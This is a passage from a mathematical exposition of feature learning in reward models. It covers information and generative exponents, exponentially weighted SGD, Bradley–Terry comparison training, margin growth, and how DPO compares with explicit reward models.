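The overlap $m=w\cdot\theta$ starts at around 0.03 in size with 1,000 inputs. A random feature has no preferred direction, and its squared components along any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each squared component is $1/d$ on average and $m$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. With 1,000 inputs, the chance that a random feature starts with an overlap above 0.5 is less than one in $10^{60}$, so adding more neurons is not a practical way to get a large initial overlap.

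Training has to amplify this small overlap, and Hermite polynomials show how strongly the data push on it. The first four are

$$\mathrm{He}_1=u,\quad \mathrm{He}_2=u^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3=u^3-3u,\quad \mathrm{He}_4=u^4-6u^2+3.$$

For a standard Gaussian $u$, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero. They work like perpendicular axes for functions, and the coefficient of a function $f$ on axis $i$ is $H_i[f]=\mathbb E[f(u)\,\mathrm{He}_i(u)]$. They also behave simply when their inputs are two different projections of the same $x$:

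$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{He}_i(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{He}_i(\theta\cdot x)\big]=i!\,m^i.$$

For $i=2$ this is the familiar fact that the squares of two Gaussians with correlation $m$ have covariance $2m^2$. Expanding both the reward and the neuron's activation $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials then gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma_*(\theta\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big]=\sum_i \frac{H_i[\sigma_*]\,H_i[\sigma]}{i!}\,m^i.$$

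At the start of training, gradient descent increases this correlation for a neuron with a positive readout. The constant term, $i=0$, doesn't depend on $m$, so it has no effect on how $m$ changes. With $m=0.032$, $m^2$ is about 0.001 and $m^4$ is about 0.000001, so the lowest non-constant term that both functions contain dominates the higher-order terms.

The information exponent of a link is the degree of the lowest non-constant term in its Hermite expansion. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the term in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* and showed how sensitive the exponent is to small changes in the link. Both $u$ and $u^3$ have exponent 1, but $u^3-3u$ has exponent 3 because subtracting $3u$ removes the linear part. The example link, $3-\mathrm{He}_4(u)$, has exponent 4. It contains $6u^2$, but the quartic term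 cancels the degree-2 part.

### How long it takes to escape

If the lowest shared degree is $k$, the slope of the correlation with respect to $m$ is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. While $m$ is small, the average effect of training is therefore

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=c\,m^{k-1}$$

for some constant $c$, which has to be positive for the overlap to grow. When $k=1$ the push does not depend on $m$, and when $k=2$ the overlap grows exponentially. For larger $k$ the push is extremely weak at the start, and the time to escape is about $d^{(k-2)/2}$. The table sets $c=1$ and follows the equation from $m=1/\sqrt d$ to $m=0.5$.

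| Lowest degree $k$ | Time with 1,000 inputs | Time with 100,000 inputs | Examples needed by online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | about $d$ |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.1 | about $d\log d$ |
| 3 | 30 | 314 | about $d^2$ |
| 4 | 498 | 49,998 | about $d^3$ |

The last column grows faster than the times because online SGD sees one noisy example per step. Let the step size be $\delta/d$. After $T$ steps, the noise along $\theta$ has accumulated like a random walk to about $\delta\sqrt T/d$. If this exceeds the starting overlap, $1/\sqrt d$, it drowns the signal, so $\delta$ can be no larger than about $\sqrt{d/T}$. The average push meanwhile needs $T\approx(d/\delta)\,d^{(k-2)/2}$ steps. Putting the largest allowed $\delta$ into that expression gives

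$$T\approx\sqrt{dT}\;d^{(k-2)/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\approx d^{\,k-1}.$$

Ben Arous and colleagues proved this rate for $k\ge3$, up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound. For the example link with $d=1{,}000$, the rate is about $10^9$ scored answers, with a step size of about $10^{-6}$.

Nearly all of those answers are used to find a usable overlap. Once $m$ has reached some fixed level, the rest of training takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, whatever the information exponent. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues used 100 examples per input for the link $u^2$ and 30,000 for $u^3-3u$, and almost all of the data was used in the search. When they started at an overlap of 0.5 instead, both links converged quickly in runs of 500 examples per input. So the loss can stay flat for most of a run even if the network eventually learns the reward, and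 starting from a pretrained feature that is only roughly right could remove the need for almost all of the examples.

### Weighting answers by their scores

The $10^9$ figure assumes that the scores enter the gradient only through averages of $y$ times some function of $x$, as they do under squared loss. A component missing from the average score then has no effect on the gradient. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of transforming the scores first, for example by squaring them. They defined the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the scores can produce. It is never larger than the information exponent of the original scores and can be much smaller.

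For the example link, squaring is enough. Using the Gaussian moments 3, 15, 105 and 945 for $u^4$ to $u^{10}$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(6u^2-u^4)^2(u^2-1)\big]=432-1080+840=192.$$

The squared reward has a degree-2 component although the reward itself has none. No transformation of the reward has a degree-1 component. The link gives the same reward for $u$ and $-u$, so every function of the reward is also symmetric and has zero correlation with $u$. The generative exponent is therefore 2.

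Higuchi and colleagues do not square the labels. They weight each example by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $\beta_1$ is a temperature used only for learning features and can differ from the temperature of the final policy. Because the final policy favours high-reward answers exponentially, errors on those answers matter more, and a loss that anticipates this should weight them more heavily. The true reward is unknown, so the observed score takes its place:

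$$\mathbb E\big[e^{y/\beta_1}\,(y-\hat r(x))^2\big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the student's score. When the readout is small, $\hat r(x)$ is close to zero and the gradient for a neuron is approximately its readout times the average of $y\,e^{y/\beta_1}\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$. An unweighted loss would give the same expression with $y$ alone in front. Weighting the examples therefore has the same effect as transforming the labels:

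$$y\;\longrightarrow\;y\,e^{y/\beta_1}=y+\frac{y^2}{\beta_1}+\frac{y^3}{2\beta_1^2}+\cdots$$

The squared label appears in the second term. At $\beta_1=10$ a score of 9 becomes 22, while a score of $-27$ shrinks to $-1.8$.

Those two numbers also show where the new signal comes from. The degree-2 coefficient of the original link is zero because the contributions from three parts of the distribution cancel. The next table gives each contribution to $\mathbb E[y\,\mathrm{He}_2(u)]$, ignoring label noise.

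| Size of the projection $u$ | Unweighted | Weighted, $\beta_1=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| 1 to 2.45 | 2.82 | 6.24 |
| Above 2.45 | −2.34 | −0.20 |
| Total | 0 | 5.4 |

When all answers are weighted equally, the very low scores of extreme answers exactly offset the high scores of moderately unusual ones. Exponential weighting almost removes the extreme answers from the training data, so their low scores no longer fully offset the high ones.

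### The recovery theorem

Let $p$ be the generative exponent of the link and let $I$ be the smallest power for which $\sigma_*^I$ has information exponent $p$. Write $U_i(\beta_1)$ for the degree-$i$ coefficient of the transformed labels. A lemma of Higuchi and colleagues states that $U_i(\beta_1)=0$ for every degree from 1 to $p-1$, at any temperature, and that for large $\beta_1$

$$U_p(\beta_1)=\frac{H_p[\sigma_*^I]}{(I-1)!\;\beta_1^{\,I-1}}+O\big(\beta_1^{-I}\big).$$

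The proof uses the expansion above. Powers of the reward lower than the $I$-th have no degree-$p$ component, so the first contribution comes from the $I$-th power and carries the factor $\beta_1^{-(I-1)}$. Above some threshold temperature that doesn't depend on $d$, the signal is therefore at least a constant times $\beta_1^{-(I-1)}$. For the example link, $p=2$ and $I=2$, so the formula gives $U_2\approx192/\beta_1$.

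The main theorem turns this signal into a number of training steps. For any fixed temperature above the threshold, with high probability a constant fraction of the neurons recover the hidden direction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the times are

$$T_{\rm weak}\sim\beta_1^{2(I-1)}\,d^{\max(p-1,\,1)},\qquad T_{\rm strong}\sim\beta_1^{2(I-1)}\,d\,\varepsilon^{-2}.$$

Weak recovery means that the overlap has grown from order $1/\sqrt d$ to at least one over a power of $\log d$. Strong recovery means that it has reached $1-\varepsilon$. Each step uses one fresh example, so the number of steps is also the number of scores used.

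| Method, for the link $6u^2-u^4$ | Growth with $d$ | At $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain online SGD | $d^3$ | $10^9$ |
| Best efficient method using only averages of $y$ times a function of $x$ | $d^2$ | $10^6$ |
| Exponentially weighted online SGD | $d$ | $10^3$ |
| Brute-force search over directions | $d$ | $10^3$ |

The second and fourth rows come from Damian and colleagues. Weighting cuts the number of scores needed by a factor of about a million compared with plain online SGD, and no method can improve on how that number grows with $d$ by more than logarithmic factors. A thousand scores are still unlikely to be enough to train this network. The table leaves out constants, and the simulations of Ben Arous and colleagues used 100 examples per input for a link with exponent 2. The table also counts only weak recovery. Reaching an overlap of 0.9 multiplies the theorem's figure by $1/0.1^2=100$,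 so in the weighted case most of the scores are used after the escape.

A higher temperature has another drawback. In the example, the bound grows with $\beta_1^2$, so doubling the temperature quadruples it. This is why Higuchi and colleagues emphasise that their threshold does not depend on $d$. Earlier analyses of a clipped version of the weights needed a temperature that grew with powers of $\log d$, which makes the weights nearly uniform and weakens their intended benefit.

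They interpret the threshold as protection against a low temperature that, in practice, would make an untrained network concentrate on a few misleading high scores. This is plausible, but the proof does not establish it. The threshold arises because the lemma's formula is an expansion for high temperatures, and the theorem does not cover temperatures below it. For the example link, again without label noise, numerical integration gives a signal of 0.18 at $\beta_1=1{,}000$, where the formula's first term predicts 0.19. The signal is 1.2 instead of 1.9 at $\beta_1=100$, and 5.4 instead of 19 at $\beta_1=10$. The formula therefore becomes inaccurate at fairly high temperatures, but the signal keeps growing as the temperature falls, reaching about 12,000 at $\beta_1=1$. The noise in the gradient does get worse at low temperature, but the lemma does not measure it.

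### Which assumptions carry the result

Assuming a polynomial link guarantees that the problem is easy once the labels are transformed. For $u$ between $-2$ and 2, the absolute value of any non-constant polynomial stays below some $K$, so a score whose absolute value exceeds $K+\tau$ must come from an answer with $|u|>2$. If we replace every such score by 1 and all others by 0, the new labels equal 1 only where $u^2-1$ is above 3, so they have a positive degree-2 coefficient. The generative exponent of a polynomial is therefore at most 2, and $d^{\max(p-1,1)}$ in the theorem is always $d$.

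Other rewards can be much harder to learn. Damian and colleagues constructed smooth link functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents, and gave evidence that efficient algorithms need at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples to find the direction, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the generative exponent. With 1,000 inputs and an exponent of 4, that is about a million examples, even with the best transformation. Nobody knows the generative exponent of human judgement, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict how much weighting would help.

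The theorem also requires $\mathbb E[\sigma'(z)\,\mathrm{He}_{p-1}(z)]\neq0$, which by integration by parts means that the student's activation must have a degree-$p$ part. For $p=2$, a student whose activation is exactly the teacher's link, $6z^2-z^4$, fails this condition because that function has no degree-2 part. The activation $-z^4$ satisfies it, with a coefficient of $-12$. Giving the student the correct functional form can therefore make the hidden direction harder to find. Ben Arous and colleagues describe an extreme mismatch, in which a student with a linear activation is trained on the reward $u^2-1$. The average loss is then flat, and the neuron moves at random.

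Higuchi and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the answer, so raters disagree equally about everything. This assumption fails in an example from Damian and colleagues, where $y=u\xi$ and $\xi$ is random with mean zero. The average score is zero for every answer, so the information exponent is infinite and plain training never finds the direction. However, the average of $y^2$ is proportional to $u^2$, and the generative exponent is 2. Exponentially weighted training would therefore turn neurons toward this direction, even though only the raters' disagreement varies along it. The weighted regression for the readout would then give higher scores to more controversial answers, because it weights high ratings more heavily than low ones. Label weighting is therefore an improvement only if disagreement does not vary with the answer, or if the developer can correct for it.

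*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that high label noise can open a large gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can find, even when the generative exponent is favourable. According to the paper, the link's symmetry plays a decisive role, and the example link is symmetric. Higuchi and colleagues keep the noise within a fixed range and absorb its effect into the constants in their rates.

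The formal recovery result also concerns a simplified update, which keeps the part of the gradient containing the label and drops the part containing the student's own output. This is again the small-output approximation, in which neurons do not interact. When both layers train together, the output soon stops being small, and neurons that have found the direction reduce the remaining error for the others.

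The independent Gaussian inputs are whitened, so their features are uncorrelated, and this student, like the linear networks, cannot learn to reward a confident tone in place of correctness. Higuchi and colleagues leave several hidden directions and richer inputs to future work. Their labels are also numerical scores rather than comparisons between answers.

The paper contains no experiments, and its seven appendices contain only proofs and calculations. A simulation of the recovery stage would take little compute. Training a student with a few hundred inputs, with and without weights, at several temperatures would show how large the constants are and whether anything goes wrong below the threshold. Until someone runs this simulation, the theorem supports a claim about how the amount of training needed grows with $d$ and with temperature, but it does not support recommending a particular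 temperature.

### The shortcut of analysing one or two steps

Following a neuron through thousands of noisy steps is laborious, and many theorists analyse a single large gradient step on a big batch of examples instead. At random starting weights, every neuron's gradient is approximately a multiple of the same vector,

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i,$$

so the step adds one shared direction to all the features. Cui and colleagues used this to model the trained weights as random weights plus a single spike, and they give a formula for the overlap between the spike and the hidden direction:

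$$\frac{h_1}{\sqrt{h_2/\alpha_0+h_1^2}},\qquad h_1=\mathbb E[u\,\sigma_*(u)],\quad h_2=\mathbb E[\sigma_*(u)^2],$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the number of examples per input. Their tanh teacher has $h_1=0.61$ and $h_2=0.39$. With 2.5 examples per input the overlap is 0.84, which explains why one step was enough for their student to reproduce the curve. For the link $6u^2-u^4$, $h_1$ is zero and so is the overlap, however many examples the step uses.

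One step has a second limitation when the reward depends on several directions. Suppose the linear part of the reward has coefficient 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity. The spike then points, up to noise, along the combination $(2,1)$, so the step doesn't create a separate feature for either attribute. The readout can fit a nonlinear function of the combination, but not a different function for each attribute.

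Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out what a second step adds when the numbers of neurons, inputs and examples are all large and comparable. They let the two step sizes grow as $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and both powers are below ½. The second step then adds up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor$$

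further directions, limited by the degree of the activation. Powers of 0.3 and 0.4 give two. Powers of 0.2 and 0.2 give none, and with reused data the two steps are then equivalent to one larger step.

Whether those directions are useful depends on whether the second step reuses the examples from the first. The second gradient contains averages of $x_i\,y_i\,\hat y_i^{\,q}$, where $\hat y_i=x_i\cdot\hat\theta$ is a linear prediction made from the first step and $q$ is a whole number. If example $i$ was used to compute $\hat\theta$, its prediction contains its own label, multiplied by about $d/n$. The average then contains $y_i^{\,q+1}$, a transformed label. With fresh examples, the prediction does not contain the example's own label, and Moniri and Hassani prove that the second step finds no direction with an information exponent above 1.

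They tested this with the link $u^3-3u$, using 14,000 inputs, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples. The second-strongest direction in the weights aligned with the hidden one when data was reused, but no direction did with fresh data. This weakens the comparison between $10^9$ and $10^3$ examples in the earlier table, because the $10^9$ figure is for training that sees every example once. Developers who train on their data more than once may get some of the benefit of transformed labels without any weighting.

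The two-step analysis fails for the example link even with reused data. The reward is symmetric, so every power of the label is symmetric too, and its average product with $u$ is zero. After any fixed number of such averages, $\theta$ and $-\theta$ remain indistinguishable, and the overlap stays near zero. Online training does find the direction, because each neuron starts with a small chance overlap, positive or negative, and weighted updates amplify it over many steps. If a one-step or two-step analysis predicts that a network cannot learn a reward, the reason may be that the analysis stops before the overlap has grown.

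## Analysing reward learning from pairwise comparisons

Raters find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each answer consistently, so developers usually train reward models on comparisons. The model still scores each answer separately, but the training data provide information only about the differences between scores. This limits what the data can determine and changes how training ends.

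### The Bradley–Terry model

Write $x^+$ for a prompt with the answer a rater preferred and $x^-$ for the same prompt with the rejected answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the chance of this choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(x^+\text{ beats }x^-)=S\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big),\qquad S(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each answer a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 gives the better answer 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training minimises the average of

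$$-\ln S\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big).$$

This is logistic regression on a difference. If the reward is linear, $r(x)=c\cdot\phi(x)$, the lead is $c\cdot(\phi(x^+)-\phi(x^-))$, so each comparison acts as one input with the label "preferred". For a two-layer network the lead is

$$\sum_j a_j\big[\sigma(w_j\cdot x^++b_j)-\sigma(w_j\cdot x^-+b_j)\big],$$

with the same weights applied to both answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that existing theorems about logistic regression with deep networks don't carry over directly, because they don't require one network to score both answers.

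That requirement restricts which preferences the model can represent. If answer A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C and beat it 88 per cent of the time. If raters instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. When each pair is compared equally often, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

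If $\Delta$ is the current lead of the preferred answer, one comparison moves the weights in the direction

$$S(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla r(x^+)-\nabla r(x^-)\big).$$

The factor $S(-\Delta)$ is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 at a lead of 3 and 0.007 at a lead of 5. The update therefore shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero, whereas under squared loss it reaches zero once the score is right and reverses if the score overshoots.

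### A free constant for each prompt

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so scores of 5 and 3 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 105 and 103. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) pick out one reward by requiring the scores for each prompt to sum to zero.

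The constant doesn't affect a policy trained on the reward, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. But it matters if a developer discards every answer that scores below 2, whatever the prompt. Whether an answer passes then depends partly on the constant, which comes from the network's architecture and starting weights rather than from the raters.

Missing comparisons leave more constants undetermined. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare answers across the pairs, the data don't show whether A is better than C. Luo and colleagues rule this out with a coverage condition, which requires the comparisons to link all the answers strongly enough. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that even with full coverage, identifying the reward a dataset leads to doesn't establish that the reward is good.

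### The margin keeps growing

Suppose a linear reward model trains on a single comparison whose feature difference has length 1. Under gradient flow from zero, the lead $m$ of the preferred answer obeys

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m+e^m=1+t.$$

For large $t$ this is very nearly $m=\ln t$.

| Training time | Lead of the preferred answer | Chance the model gives the rejected answer |
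|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |

The model got the ranking right at the first step, and everything after that only increased its confidence. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version for linear models. If some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent produces

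$$c(t)=\hat c\,\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat c$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every comparison a lead of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat c$ points in the maximum-margin direction. Since the weights never settle, Zhao treats this direction as the solution that training selects.

In the earlier tone example, comparing a confident correct answer with a hesitant wrong one gives a feature difference of $(2,6)$, so the weights grow along $(1,3)$. The model then scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one, by 0.8 times the training margin. Under squared loss, this lead stopped at 1.6, but with comparisons it keeps growing with more training. When the training margin reaches 6.9, the lead is 5.5 and the model gives the wrong ranking a probability of 99.6 per cent.

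If 1 per cent of the comparisons show a hesitant correct answer beating a confident wrong one, with feature difference $(2,-6)$, the maximum-margin direction becomes $(1,0)$, which rewards correctness alone. The direction would be the same if only one comparison in a million were of this kind. With 1 per cent, however, gradient flow takes until about time 40 to rank the rare pairs correctly, although the model assigns 95 per cent probability to the correct ranking of the common pairs by time 0.6. The weight on tone then settles near 0.38, while the weight on correctness grows from 3.3 at time 1,000 to 6.8 at time 1,000,000. A thousandfold increase in training time therefore only halves the relative influence of tone. Soudry and colleagues proved that this slow convergence is typical, with the loss falling as $1/t$ but the error in the direction falling only as $1/\ln t$.

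Disagreement between raters stops the growth. If nine out of ten raters prefer the same answer, the best lead is $\ln 9$, about 2.2. But if each pair has only one judgement, a large network can often rank all the training pairs correctly, and then the scale of its rewards depends on when training stops. A score difference of 7 is therefore not evidence of a strong human preference. (Scale matters later because doubling every reward has the same effect on a policy as halving the temperature.)

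Soudry and colleagues stress that the maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, can move the weights towards a different final direction. Large models are usually trained with these optimisers, so it is safer to predict that their margin will grow than to predict the direction of their weights.

### Bounds for deep reward networks

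Luo and colleagues ask how many comparisons a deep ReLU network needs to learn a reward model. They measure regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the answer that the learned model scores highest. An inaccurate reward model can have no regret if its errors are too small to change which answer scores highest, so regret also depends on how much better the best answer is than the others.

Their margin condition limits how often that gap is small. For any given alternative, the share of prompts on which the best answer beats it with probability below $\tfrac12+t$ must be at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. Near-ties can be common when $\alpha$ is near 0 and become very rare as it approaches 1. If the learned reward has mean squared error $E$, the regret is then at most a constant times $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$. For $E=0.01$, and leaving out the constant, this bound is 0.22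 with no margin condition ($\alpha=0$), 0.1 at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and close to 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

The error $E$ has two sources. A small network can't represent the true reward accurately, and a large one fits the accidents of the sample. Luo and colleagues balance these by keeping the width fixed and letting the depth grow roughly as the square root of the number of comparisons $N$. For $d$ inputs and a reward with $\gamma$ bounded derivatives, the regret then falls, apart from logarithms, as

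$$N^{-\gamma/[(d+2\gamma)(3-2\alpha)]}.$$

The guaranteed regret falls extremely slowly as comparisons are added. With 10 inputs and $\gamma=1$, halving it takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons when preferences are as clear as possible, and about 69 billion times as many without the margin condition.

Luo and colleagues ran simulations with 10 inputs, two possible answers, a wavy true reward and 16,384 training comparisons. They varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 and its depth from 3 to 13. Regret fell as the networks grew and then rose again, as the theory predicts, but many different sizes did almost equally well. For the same number of comparisons and $\gamma=1$, the theorem's formulas give a network about 46,000 neurons wide and 43,000 layers deep. The simulations therefore support the trade-off but give no reason to use the prescribed sizes.

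In a second experiment, they turned between 10 and 80 per cent of the comparisons into near coin flips. Regret rose and varied more between runs. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. Filtering has a drawback that their regret measure doesn't capture, because the model learns from near-ties that two answers are about equally good. Without near-ties, the remaining comparisons are easier to separate, and there is less to keep the margin from growing.

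All these bounds are statistical guarantees about the network with the highest likelihood among all networks of a given size. Gradient descent may never find that network, and Luo and colleagues explicitly leave optimisation out of their study. The bounds therefore can't show which features gradient descent would learn or how long it would take.

### Training the policy without a separate reward model

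Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Since the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward must be

$$r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

The constant cancels in a comparison, so developers can put the log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. In the earlier two-answer example at $\beta=1$, the difference between the best policy's log-ratios equals the true reward difference of 1.

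Whether this saves data depends on which is simpler, the reward or the policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two methods for a linear reward with $d_R$ features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. Assuming perfect optimisation, the shortfall in true reward after $n$ comparisons scales as

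$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ with a reward model},\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ with DPO},$$

plus a cost for staying near the reference policy, which grows with $\beta$. A developer with a reward model can lower $\beta$ to reduce that cost. With DPO, lowering $\beta$ makes the other term worse, and the best compromise is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, for a shortfall of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

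With 10,000 comparisons and 100 features each for the reward and the policy, the bound for both methods is about 0.1. If the reward needs 100 features but the policy needs 10,000, DPO's bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing because Nika and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1. They also conclude that a reward model does better when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they call the usual case for language models. But both bounds exceed 1 in that case, so comparing them is weak evidence about actual performance.

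The order can reverse when the true reward isn't linear. If the best linear fit is wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the bound for the reward model increases by $2\epsilon$, however much data there is. Lowering $\beta$ as the amount of data grows can shrink DPO's extra term. This comparison favours DPO by construction, because it assumes that the policy class contains an optimal policy but that the reward class doesn't contain the true reward.

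Both methods assume the logistic curve $S$. Suppose raters click at random 10 per cent of the time, so that the true chance of preferring the better answer is $0.05+0.9\,S(\Delta)$. A Bradley–Terry fit to each pair separately would estimate a true lead of 1 as 0.89 and a true lead of 5 as 2.8, understating the large lead far more.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops the assumed curve and requires only that the chance a rater prefers one answer over another rises with the reward difference. Each candidate policy implies a log-ratio difference for every pair of answers. For each policy, his simplest method fits the increasing curve that best predicts the raters' choices from these differences, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that the chosen policy converges to the best one as data accumulate, if the policy class contains the best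 policy and some regularity conditions hold. He gives no convergence rate for this method.

When there are at least three answers and enough variety among them, bending the curve cannot compensate for bending the rewards, because leads must add. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Cubing these leads gives 1, 1 and 8, which no set of scores can produce. An unknown curve therefore leaves undetermined only a positive number that multiplies all the leads. Kallus sets this scale by fixing the policy's allowed divergence from the reference policy. The scale then no longer depends on how large the margins were when training stopped, although the relative sizes of the rewards still can.

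Kallus calls his model a single-index model because preferences depend on one number per comparison. A neural network can compute that number, so the model has no hidden input direction like the one Higuchi and colleagues recover from scores. His guarantee applies to the likelihood maximiser rather than to training, and he warns that this method's loss surface can be rough.

### Training dynamics with frozen features

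Im and Li (2024) gave an early analysis of training itself in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They studied DPO on a task in which a language model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say a given statement. In their theory, training changes only the unembedding layer, the final matrix that turns a hidden representation into a score for each token (a word or word fragment). Because the representations are frozen, training is again logistic regression.

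For each behaviour $i$, let $b_i$ be the average representation of statements the model should accept minus the average for those it should reject. When a model trains on one behaviour, the first step moves the weights along that behaviour's $b_i$, and moves them further if $b_i$ is larger. When it trains on several at once, the first step follows the average $\bar b$, and behaviour $i$ improves in proportion to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. If two behaviours have perpendicular differences of lengths 3 and 1, the first improves nine times as fast as the second, even if people care much more about the second.

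Im and Li tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open 7-billion-weight model from 2023, using statements written to express or contradict particular traits. The loss fell faster for traits with well-separated representations, both when they trained only the last layer and when they trained every weight. Results on Mistral-7B were similar. When they reversed the labels and retrained, models that had already been through DPO learned the new preferences faster than the original model did, apparently because the first round had pushed the two groups of representations further apart. Im and Li measured this movement, which can't be derived from the frozen-feature theory, and used it to explain the faster learning.

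In their task, the possible responses are the same during training and testing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the test responses are new. It compares an explicit reward model, which applies a trained readout $u$ to the hidden representation $h(x)$ of a prompt and response, with the implicit reward $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ that DPO trains. Both can start from the same language model and use the same comparisons and loss.

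With frozen representations, one small step on a comparison changes the explicit reward of another answer $\bar x$ by

$$\eta\,S(-\Delta)\;h(\bar x)\cdot\big(h(x^+)-h(x^-)\big).$$

A paraphrase of the preferred answer therefore gains reward if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, even if the paraphrase and the preferred answer share no words.

One-token answers show how the implicit reward differs. Suppose raters prefer "Yes" to "No". The normalising term cancels in the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the difference depends only on the unembedding rows for those two tokens, and training changes only those rows. The rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" start equal and change only through the shared normalising term, so they stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model scores exactly 50 per cent on pairs of unseen tokens,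 whatever the representations. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin direction ranks correctly.

For longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than a tie on paraphrases. A training step that raises the reward of a preferred answer can lower the reward of its paraphrase, because raising one token's probability can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place. Razin and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion weights to prefer four expressions of agreement over four of disagreement, updating all the weights. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models scored 100 per cent and the implicit ones 2 per cent. The one-token theorem predicts 50 per cent for the implicit models, so this result supports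 the more general analysis of a training step.

They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion weights on two larger datasets.

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
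| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row fits the theory best. In the third row, the implicit models did better by 10 points, which the theory does not explain. Razin and colleagues say other factors probably affect how these models generalise.

They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because these models must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to its start, implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time but never generated one. A theorem explains this gap by showing that the policy can give correct answers a lead of $\delta$ without raising their total probability by more than a factor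 of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a correct answer that starts at one in a billion can remain rarer than one in 40,000.

### Learning features from comparisons

A literature search found no end-to-end proof that a two-layer network trained from random weights learns features from comparisons and then fits the reward.

The first phase of such a proof is easy to sketch. Suppose each comparison pairs two independent Gaussian inputs, and the readout is still so small that every lead is close to zero. The average gradient for a neuron is then the same as in training on scores, with the score $y$ replaced by

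$$2p(x)-1,$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance that $x$ beats a random opponent. Comparisons therefore transform the labels without anyone choosing a transformation.

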